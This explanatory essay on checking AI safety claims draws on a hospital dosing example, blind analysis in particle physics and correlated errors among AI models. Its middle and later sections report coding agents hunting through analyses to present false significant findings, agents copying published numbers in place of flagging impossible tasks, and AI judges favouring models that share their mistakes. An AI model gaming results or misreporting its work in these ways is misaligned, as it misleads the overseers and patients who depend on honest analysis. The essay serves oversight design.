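Specialists sometimes reject the right answer. Suppose the AI system is right 70% of the time and the organiser sends out 4,000 files, each with four possible answers. Perfect specialists would confirm 1,000 answers and reject 3,000. If specialists wrongly rejected 5% of those 1,000 correct answers, the accuracy estimate based on rejections would drop from 70% to about 67%. This modest error is on the safe side because it understates how often the system is right.

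A specialist's mistake is more dangerous when the same thing has misled the AI system. The system would have given 300 of the 3,000 wrong answers that the specialists should reject. If an unusual scan or a popular misconception misled the specialists too, and they confirmed 60 of those 300, the estimate would rise to about 76% and make the system look better.

The protocol also requires each answer to fall within exactly one specialist's field. Fields overlap, but Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling this, as well as biased and uncertain answers. An answer that falls in no specialist's field is harder to deal with. If the hospital has no blood specialist, nobody can reject a diagnosis of blood disease, and a system that guessed "blood disease" whenever it was unsure would appear never to make a mistake.

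Sometimes the right answer is not on the list. If a patient has a kidney disease, for example, all four specialists can truthfully say no. The AI system is bound to be wrong about this patient, but a randomly chosen specialist will reject its answer only a quarter of the time. For a group of such patients, q would be 0.75 and the formula would give an accuracy of 25%, although the true figure is zero. In general, the formula gives an accuracy of 1/K on questions where every option is wrong. The organiser can look for such cases by sending a few files to all the specialists. If everyone says no, either the list is incomplete or somebody has made a mistake.

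Many AI outputs don't come with a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open questions into multiple-choice ones. When a large software service fails, for example, the engineers for each component can say whether their component caused the failure. Similarly, after an overdose, the hospital could ask the pharmacologist, the programmer, the device engineer and the nurse whether the cause was in their part. But if the cause was a mismatch between two parts, all four might say no.

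Even when every assumption holds, the result is an average. An accuracy of 70% could help a hospital choose between two diagnostic systems, but it would not show which patients were misdiagnosed. In a single safety report, rejections can show that a claim is false, but they can show that it is true only by ruling out every alternative.

### Judging outside one's field with AI help

An organiser with an empty cell may be tempted to ask a specialist from a neighbouring field to fill it with an AI system's help. For instance, the nurse could ask a model to explain the pharmacology and then judge the claim herself.

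An early experiment made this look promising. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a less encouraging explanation for part of the original result, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can beat both the person and the model because each knows some things the other doesn't. However, it doesn't require the person to recognise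 when the model is wrong, and its advantage shrinks as the model learns more of what the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know much about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right about 75% of the time.

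In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. Half also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers. Participants who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

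Overall accuracy is an imperfect measure of a checker, however, because someone who accepts every answer catches no errors. The model was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 times in total, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. They also failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. That could be a good trade if approving a wrong dose is much worse than double-checking a right one. But not all 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

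The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to look into when checking its answer. The list did not help, as that group scored 73% and the other 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned a bonus for each right answer and had somewhat different instructions. The lists may have failed to help partly because of their quality, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

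The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A long answer contains many claims, most of them true even if the conclusion is false, so someone who looks up three of the true ones may trust the conclusion more. A nurse checking the kidney formula could make the same mistake if she confirmed the definition of each term but never asked whether the formula applies to her patients.

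Ten more people did the same work without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 were bunched around 74%, close to the model's own 75%, as expected if most of them were largely following the model. Seeing the model's answer may have helped the weaker researchers and held back the stronger ones, but this is only a tentative finding because the group without AI answers had just ten people and was not part of the randomised comparison.

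The experiments have several limitations. Everyone in the randomised part of the second experiment saw the model's answer before doing any research, so the results don't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing it. Web searches may mislead people on some of the questions. The models date from 2023, and the participants were not specialists one field away from their own. The results also don't rule out that better forms of AI help would work. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people corrected some wrong beliefs after watching two AI systems argue with each other. However, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who simply heard a modern model argue for its own answer.

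The claim table should therefore not count a judgement from someone outside the field as a specialist's. If the nurse consults a model about the kidney formula, the table should record that she is a nurse, what she thought beforehand and the model's answer. Otherwise the hospital may rely on the AI system's assessment of its own work, recorded under the nurse's name.

### Giving a model the missing specialist's place

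The organiser could also ask a second AI model to fill the empty cell by itself. A current model may do this well when the claim has a definite answer, such as whether a formula matches the published one. Specialists also make judgements that nobody can look up, such as whether a study is good enough to rely on or which of two designs is more likely to fail.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on one such judgement, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. A model's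 answer counts as correct if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on how often the scores of researchers outside that discussion agreed.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the research. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was swapped. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. An organiser can guard against the order effect by running every comparison in both orders and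 discarding the answers that change.

The human judgements were far from perfect too. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues reviewed the recorded discussions and found that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct mistakes like these. Other disagreements came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out (23%) or different views about what matters in a proposal (21%). So a single specialist's verdict on a question of judgement may be worth little unless the specialist is confident and has discussed it with someone else in the field.

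Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment was right, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals were better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough basis for their judgments. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might help, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

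A model can seem to match human judgement without being able to tell good work from bad. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals had an average error of 0.48 relative to the human panel's, compared with 0.57 for a typical human reviewer. But the highest correlation between any AI judge's scores and the human scores was only 0.46. A judge who gave every proposal a middling score could have a small average error and still be no help in choosing between them.

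An organiser who wants a model to stand in for, say, a toxicologist should therefore test whether it can separate sound claims from unsound ones. A few hundred old claims that toxicologists have already judged would be enough, provided the model has not seen the verdicts. A smaller test is risky. *TASTE* has only 92 pairs, and with so few, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone would also have to take responsibility for the model's verdicts, and a hospital with no toxicologist may have nobody competent to do that. In that case the cell should stay empty, and the people who decide whether to use the dosing system should know it is empty.

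## Fixing the method before anyone sees the result

The result of an analysis can be wrong even when every step looks sound to the specialists who check it, because the author may have chosen those steps for the answer they gave. If the author first tried and dropped nine other reasonable methods, a statistician who checks the finished work won't see them. Physicists guard against this by blinding, which means hiding the result, or anything that would reveal it, until they have fixed the method.

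### How choosing a method can create a result

Suppose the hospital has used its dosing software for a year, and the software makes no difference to kidney injuries. An AI system searching the records for a benefit could compare all patients, only those over 65, only those in intensive care, and so on. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. With one comparison chosen in advance, the risk of a false finding is 5%. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that none is significant is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. Real comparisons overlap, since some patients over 65 are also in intensive care. This lowers the figure, but it stays above 5%.

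Small preferences can add up in the same way. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman imagine a search that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, or cuts, that should each keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain. If the physicists set each cut where it happens to keep 1% more than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is three times the normal random variation of about 30, so it looks like a signal even though there is none. They admit that averaging a 1% bias per cut is hard without a determined effort or some initial luck.

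Bias can also affect when experimenters stop checking their work. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who look for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted value and stop once it agrees. This may have happened in the 1930s, when four measurements of the speed of light clustered about 17 kilometres per second below the true value. Klein and Roodman looked at the history of four quantities in particle physics and found that new measurements tended to be closer to previously published averages than to the modern values. They note that shared techniques could also explain this.

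AI agents can search through analyses much faster than people. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Agents sometimes corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data. In another trial, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

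Unlike a person, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its results. They rerun the agent on many subsets of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it originally reported a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 3% of the time. If the agent chooses that analysis twice as often on subsets where the result looks at least that strong as it does across all subsets, the corrected p-value doubles to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The method takes many runs and cannot correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing a disappointing answer.

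Specifying the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem, but the agent could not adapt its method to what it finds in the data. Blinding is a compromise that lets analysts adapt to almost everything except the answer.

### How physicists hide the answer

If physicists know where a signal would appear, they can hide that part of the data. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron, which standard theory did not predict. Such a decay would have a known combination of mass and sideways momentum. The physicists hid a box around that region and used the events outside it to set their cuts, the rules for which events to keep. When they opened the box, it was empty, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay happens. If they had seen the events in the box from the start, they could have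 found something odd about an unwelcome event and adjusted a cut to remove it. The method requires enough data outside the box to make a good estimate of how many background events should be inside.

A hidden box is less useful for precise measurements, because the physicists have to study the very events they are measuring. The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, hid the number instead. Its fitting program displayed

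hidden value = (±1) × true value + C

where a random number generator secretly chose both the sign and the constant C. In units of one ten-thousandth, theorists expected a value between a few and about 15, and the experiment aimed for a precision of 1 to 2. C came from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60, which was wide enough to hide any plausible answer.

Suppose the fit gives 20, the secret sign is minus and C is −47. The screen shows −20 − 47 = −67. A physicist then improves a calibration, which changes the fit to 23, and the screen shows −70. She can see that the calibration changed the result by 3, but not whether the result rose or fell, or whether it moved closer to an earlier measurement, so she has to judge the calibration on its merits. At the end, the team recovers the answer by subtracting the displayed value from C: −47 − (−70) = 23. KTeV had to reveal the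 sign early to finish studying its errors, but it kept the offset secret until a week before announcing the result.

Two groups can also analyse the same data with different secret offsets, so that neither drifts towards the other's answer. Once both have finished, they switch to the same secret sign and offset. If one group then gets −70 and the other −64, they know their answers differ by 6 and can look for the reason without knowing either answer.

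Physicists can also develop the method on simulated data and put in the real data only after the collaboration has agreed to accept the result, whatever it is. Junk and Lyons explain that physicists often use control samples as well, because simulations can miss features of the real detector. These are real events that fail one or more of the selection rules and so contain little or no signal. They can reveal a bad calibration or an unknown source of background while the team can still deal with it.

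Physicists can also develop the method on a small random share of the real data and then apply it to the rest. A cut that looks good because of a chance cluster of events in the small sample probably won't do as well on the remaining data. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO tuned one search on 10% of its data and left that portion out of the final result. Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the sample out if it exceeds about 30% of the data, because the tuning could otherwise noticeably affect the answer.

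When the answer is a count, a team can hide it by changing the count. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory added an unknown number of neutrons from another source to its data and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20 and 40%, then reversed both changes before publication. Unlike secret test signals, these additions were meant to hide the answer, and the physicists knew they had been made.

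### Free quarks and BABAR

Quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, have one third or two thirds of the electron's charge and, according to theory, cannot exist alone. In 1977, after twelve years of work, William Fairbank and his collaborators at Stanford believed they had found fractional charges on two levitated niobium balls, according to Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). By 1981 the group had reported 39 measurements, 14 of which showed a fractional charge. The physicists could see the charge from each measurement while they decided whether to accept the run and which corrections to apply.

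The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge and subtract it only after the physicists had made all their decisions. If the uncorrected charge was 0.20 and the random number was 0.54, the screen would show 0.74. A correction of 0.13 would bring the real charge to 0.33, the value someone hoping for a quark would want, but the physicists would only see 0.74 become 0.87.

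*Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008) reports that the group adopted the suggestion but published no further results, and considers the discovery probably spurious. The Particle Data Group's *Free Quark Searches* (2026) reports that experiments have found no evidence of free quarks. Physicists tell the story as a success for blinding, and it probably was one. But the group may have stopped publishing for other reasons, and the blind measurements that could settle the matter never appeared.

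BABAR, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, used blinding routinely. It measured a difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of particles called B mesons, which earlier evidence suggested was about 0.7. Adding a secret offset could hide the number, but the physicists also needed to inspect a plot of decay times, where two curves made the difference easy to see. So they flipped one of the curves and shifted both by a secret amount. By the third public result, they had learned that a single curve combining the two was enough for their checks, so they dropped the more complicated scheme.

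Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, recalls that the BABAR collaboration had reservations about blinding at first but came to use it as a standard method, often as part of internal review. Colleagues examined an analysis and asked for changes while the result was still hidden. The analysts unblinded it only when a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. This also guards against bias in the reviewers, who cannot overlook a method's flaws because they like the result. However, *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* notes that BABAR discovered a particle called the D<sub>sJ</sub>*(2317) in an analysis that was not blind. In an exploratory search, physicists may not know which region to hide.

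### What to hide from the AI system and its checkers

People often tell an AI system what answer they expect. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation may influence an agent's results more than the data do. A hospital that wants an unbiased analysis of its dosing software should therefore not tell the AI system that it hopes for fewer kidney injuries.

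A team that fixes its method in advance should also keep earlier results out of the files it gives the AI. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 221 results from 54 papers using the original data and code. Ten of the results could not be reproduced because something was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. When the researchers also supplied the published papers, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% of the impossible cases and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected numbers from the papers. These rates come from only ten tasks, each run three times. Overall, the papers helped a little, raising Claude Code's accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. Supplying a paper's methods without its results might keep most of that benefit.

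Withholding a paper doesn't help if the model was trained on it. Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign of this problem. Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) as on earlier ones (93.3%). It correctly identified the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from anonymised files. But a model is much more likely to have memorised a value that textbooks repeat, such as how fast healthy kidneys clear vancomycin.

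One way around this is to change the data so that the remembered value is no longer the right answer. In the early 1930s, the physicist Frank Dunnington used a similar method on himself while measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to make one angle in the apparatus close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he measured that angle only after finishing everything else. A hospital pharmacist could multiply all the drug levels in a copy of the records by 1.25 without telling the AI system. If patients clear the drug from 4 litres of blood an hour, the altered records will show 3.2. If the system reports 3.2, the pharmacist multiplies by 1.25 to get the real figure. If it reports the textbook value of 4, it may be relying on memory. This works only for quantities that scale in a simple way, and the altered records must never reach the software used to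 treat patients.

The checkers should not see the conclusion too early either. Researching a question can make people more confident in a wrong answer they have already seen, as it did in experiments by Recchia and colleagues. A pharmacologist can decide whether an analysis should exclude patients on dialysis without knowing whether the exclusion makes the software look safer. The organiser could give her a copy with the main results blanked out. She still needs the rest of the output to notice what is missing, and Klein and Roodman also advise hiding as little as possible.

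However, an AI system usually delivers its method and result together. By then it has seen the data and may have chosen its method to suit them, and hiding the result from the checkers cannot undo that. The hospital should therefore start by withholding some patients' records from the system, say a random third. Once the specialists have approved the method, the hospital can run it unchanged on those records. A mathematical proof has no comparable data to withhold, so blinding helps mainly with outputs that draw conclusions from data.

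If two pharmacologists assess the same formula, each should record a verdict before seeing the other's, because an approval is weaker evidence when the assessor has already seen someone else's. They can then discuss the formula and correct any misreadings. The organiser should decide beforehand what to do if they still disagree. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives similar advice to collaborations in which several groups analyse the same data. A collaboration that decides after seeing the numbers may present them in whichever way gives the answer it prefers.

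### Blinding AI agents in physics

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, argue that AI agents should optimise an analysis only on simulated samples and keep the observed data for the final test. An agent that has not seen the random fluctuations in the real data cannot adapt its method to them. The final test can also expose bugs the agent introduced. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can reject a bad proof however the agent found it, but physics has no equivalent, and unblinding is irreversible. Learning algorithms may also exploit quirks in the simulations that are absent from real data. A framework in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) also requires a person's approval before agents can examine the signal region.

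In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used several of these safeguards when an agent reproduced a published simulation study for a future collider. Before evaluating the main results, they froze the definitions of what to measure and which events to select. They also fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine which random events a simulation generates, so that the agent could not keep rerunning the simulation until it got a lucky sample. They recorded a checksum for each file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that they could detect later changes. The agent needed explicit human authorisation to change the frozen definitions or start a large production run.

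The agent's results came within about 2% of the four published values. Gao and colleagues had told it not to use those values, but it could still access them, so the researchers do not claim that the analysis was blind. They suggest hiding the target numbers in future tests. The hospital should likewise keep its held-back records on a computer that the AI system cannot access, rather than just telling it not to look at them.

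The same project shows why an early result needs caution. In a first sample of 1,000 events, one selection step seemed to shift the main quantity by 0.661. With the final definitions, the same events gave a shift of 0.235, with an uncertainty of 0.273. The full sample of 200,000 events gave about 0.04, with an uncertainty of 0.019. Reporting the first number would have overstated the effect by a factor of about 16.

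Other projects have let their agents see the answer. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the published version of the measurement they were to make and later compared the new result with it. Physicists had to approve each important step, which can catch mistakes. But agreement with the published result is weaker evidence when the agents had that result from the start.

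Freezing a method also requires someone to write down its details. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026) found that agents could carry a convention from one analysis into another without saying so. In one example, an agent used the wrong starting point when measuring how far a particle had travelled. The paper recommends that the agent document the conventions before it writes any code, and that a person verify them.

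### Errors that blinding leaves in place

Blinding does not correct faulty instruments or wrong assumptions. If nurses often record the wrong time for a blood sample and everyone analysing the data assumes the times are right, hiding the result will not fix the error.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) objects that blinding can even make such errors harder to find and can prevent physicists from studying unexpected events in the hidden region. Klein and Roodman take the danger of missing something unexpected seriously. They quote the physicist Burton Richter, who was searching for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing the background because an earlier experiment had suggested a very low limit on the size of any signal. Then he heard that another laboratory had found a signal about 100 times larger than that limit. He looked and found it in his own data too, where he could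 have seen it on the first day. Examining a small share of the data in full would have revealed it.

Sometimes a problem becomes obvious only after unblinding. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule that nothing should change at that point unless people would think the team stupid not to change it. Its example is a search for dark matter in which all the candidate events occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong, but they recommend that the paper state which changes came after unblinding. When BABAR added new data to an earlier blind analysis, it no longer called the updated result blind if it had also improved its methods in the meantime.

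A hospital that changes an analysis after unblinding should record the reason and report the results from both versions. It could easily keep asking an AI system for new versions until one showed the benefit it wanted.

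## Reaching the same result by separate routes

A separate route is a second derivation of the same result that shares as few people, tools, data and assumptions with the first as possible. Someone who derives the result from different records, or by a different method, might notice wrong times on blood samples, which blinding cannot reveal.

Rerunning an analysis is a weaker check. When a physics student graduates, the next student often begins by reproducing the old result from the same data and software. Junk and Lyons point out that this tests only the computing, because reproducing a flawed result also reproduces its flaws. A hospital that runs an AI system's code twice likewise learns nothing about whether the code uses the right formula.

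### How collaborations duplicate their work

Large colliders usually have several detectors. The LHC's predecessor, LEP, had four, and the PEP ring in California had five. The detectors on a ring record the same kinds of collisions but use different technologies. Junk and Lyons explain that physicists consider this a better investment than exact copies, partly because any one technology may turn out to be weak for some purposes. The rival collaborations also keep unfinished results from each other. At the LHC, ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at the same time in 2012. A fault in one detector's electronics would not have affected the other, but an error in a theory they shared could have affected both.

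Several teams in one collaboration may also analyse the same data with different machine-learning methods. Junk and Lyons recommend publishing the analysis expected to be most sensitive, regardless of its result. A hospital that asks three AI systems to analyse its records could choose which analysis to report by the same rule and use the other two as checks.

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which links radio observatories around the world, separated its teams more strictly when trying to make the first picture of a black hole, at the centre of the galaxy M87. A few observatories cannot record enough data to determine a picture completely, so the result depends on choices such as which measurements to discard. The collaboration had no earlier picture for comparison and worried that its members would talk each other into seeing what they expected. It therefore divided the work among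 four teams, as *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes.

The teams worked for seven weeks without contact and could not discuss their images, or even which observatories seemed to have poor data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image out of bright points. The other two used methods that search for an image that fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness. The teams uploaded their images to a website, which measured how similar the images were before anyone saw them side by side.

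All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and brightness varied substantially from image to image. One team had assumed more than twice as much total light as the others. The comparison therefore gave much stronger evidence for the ring and its diameter than for the finer details.

The four routes still had a lot in common. Every team used the same preliminary data, so a calibration error could have affected all the images. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) adds that trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the measurements before making any picture, so the teams may also have shared an expectation. In a second stage, the collaboration tested automated versions of the methods on artificial data made from known images. These included ringless shapes, such as a disc and a pair of bright spots,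 which would have exposed a method that drew rings whatever the data. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) describes how the collaboration then averaged the images from three such methods to make the final picture.

Keeping teams separate is harder the second time. The collaboration used five teams for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but according to *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023), the team members already knew about problems in the data from earlier work. The teams were also uncomfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers let each submit three.

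### How much a second check adds

Suppose each of two checks misses an error with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If the misses have a correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, the probability that both miss it is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2, both checks miss 4% of errors when r is 0. When r is 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The share rises because the second check now misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, while an unrelated check would miss 20% of them. When r is 1, the second check adds nothing and 20% of errors get past both.

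The two checks may have different miss rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + r√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

A more independent check is not always a better one. If a hospital replaces its second check with one that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the first but misses 30% of errors, 11.5% of errors will get past both checks, hardly better than the 12% before. Measuring the miss rates and the correlation requires known errors, such as planted ones.

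With three or more checks, you can't work out how many errors will get past all of them from the correlation between each pair alone. Suppose an output contains 1,000 errors, each of three checks misses 200, and each pair has 40 misses in common, as independent checks would. The number of errors that get past all three could be anywhere from 0, if each pair shares a different 40, to 40, if every pair shares the same 40. Fully independent checks would let through 8.

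Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this effect with 67 AI models from 21 providers. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

### Separately written programs

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several people each write a version of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

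Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and in some tests eight failed together. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave similar answers.

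In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

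Majority voting still reduced failures, though correlated errors made it less effective than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

In both experiments, all the programs came from one specification. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used separate specifications in three specification languages, but the same person wrote them all and could have put the same misunderstanding into each. An AI prompt can cause the same problem. If the hospital's instructions give the wrong target for vancomycin's blood level, five models may all write code that uses it. A second person should therefore work from the hospital's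 original requirements to write the instructions for the second route.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, mostly answering ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more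 mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

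A large panel of AI judges can therefore contain surprisingly little independent judgement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

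9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Sentence difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

A minority answer can be valuable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had given the correct answer. A hospital checking a safety claim should treat a dissenting model as a reason to investigate instead of letting the majority overrule it. Dissenters are often wrong, so specialists will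 have to spend time on false alarms.

Choosing models from different companies seems to do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair is more informative than checking who made the models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when the models estimated unfamiliar quantities.

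Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a better way to choose models. They compress two models' answers to the same prompts together, as in a zip file. Answers with a similar structure compress better together, which suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. When they used this measure to select groups of five dissimilar models, the groups' majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups.

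Nearly all these experiments measured how models answer short questions. The models' errors could be more or less alike when they check a long safety report, and newer models may behave differently. The trend among more accurate models gives little reason to expect that progress alone will make their errors independent.

### When separate results agree and are wrong

In 2003, four physics experiments reported evidence for a particle called the Θ<sup>+</sup>, made of four quarks and an antiquark. Six more experiments supported it over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists won national prizes. But other experiments, many with much more data, found no sign of it. One team that had reported the particle repeated its measurement with many more events and did not find it. Junk and Lyons conclude that the Θ<sup>+</sup> does not exist.

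The ten experiments had separate data but were all wrong. Junk and Lyons suggest that the reasons were poor estimates of the background, weak statistical methods and bad luck. They also note that physicists selected events, and settled on the particle's mass, without blinding. Once the first reports had given a mass, later teams knew where to look for a bump in their own data, so they shared an expectation even though they used separate equipment.

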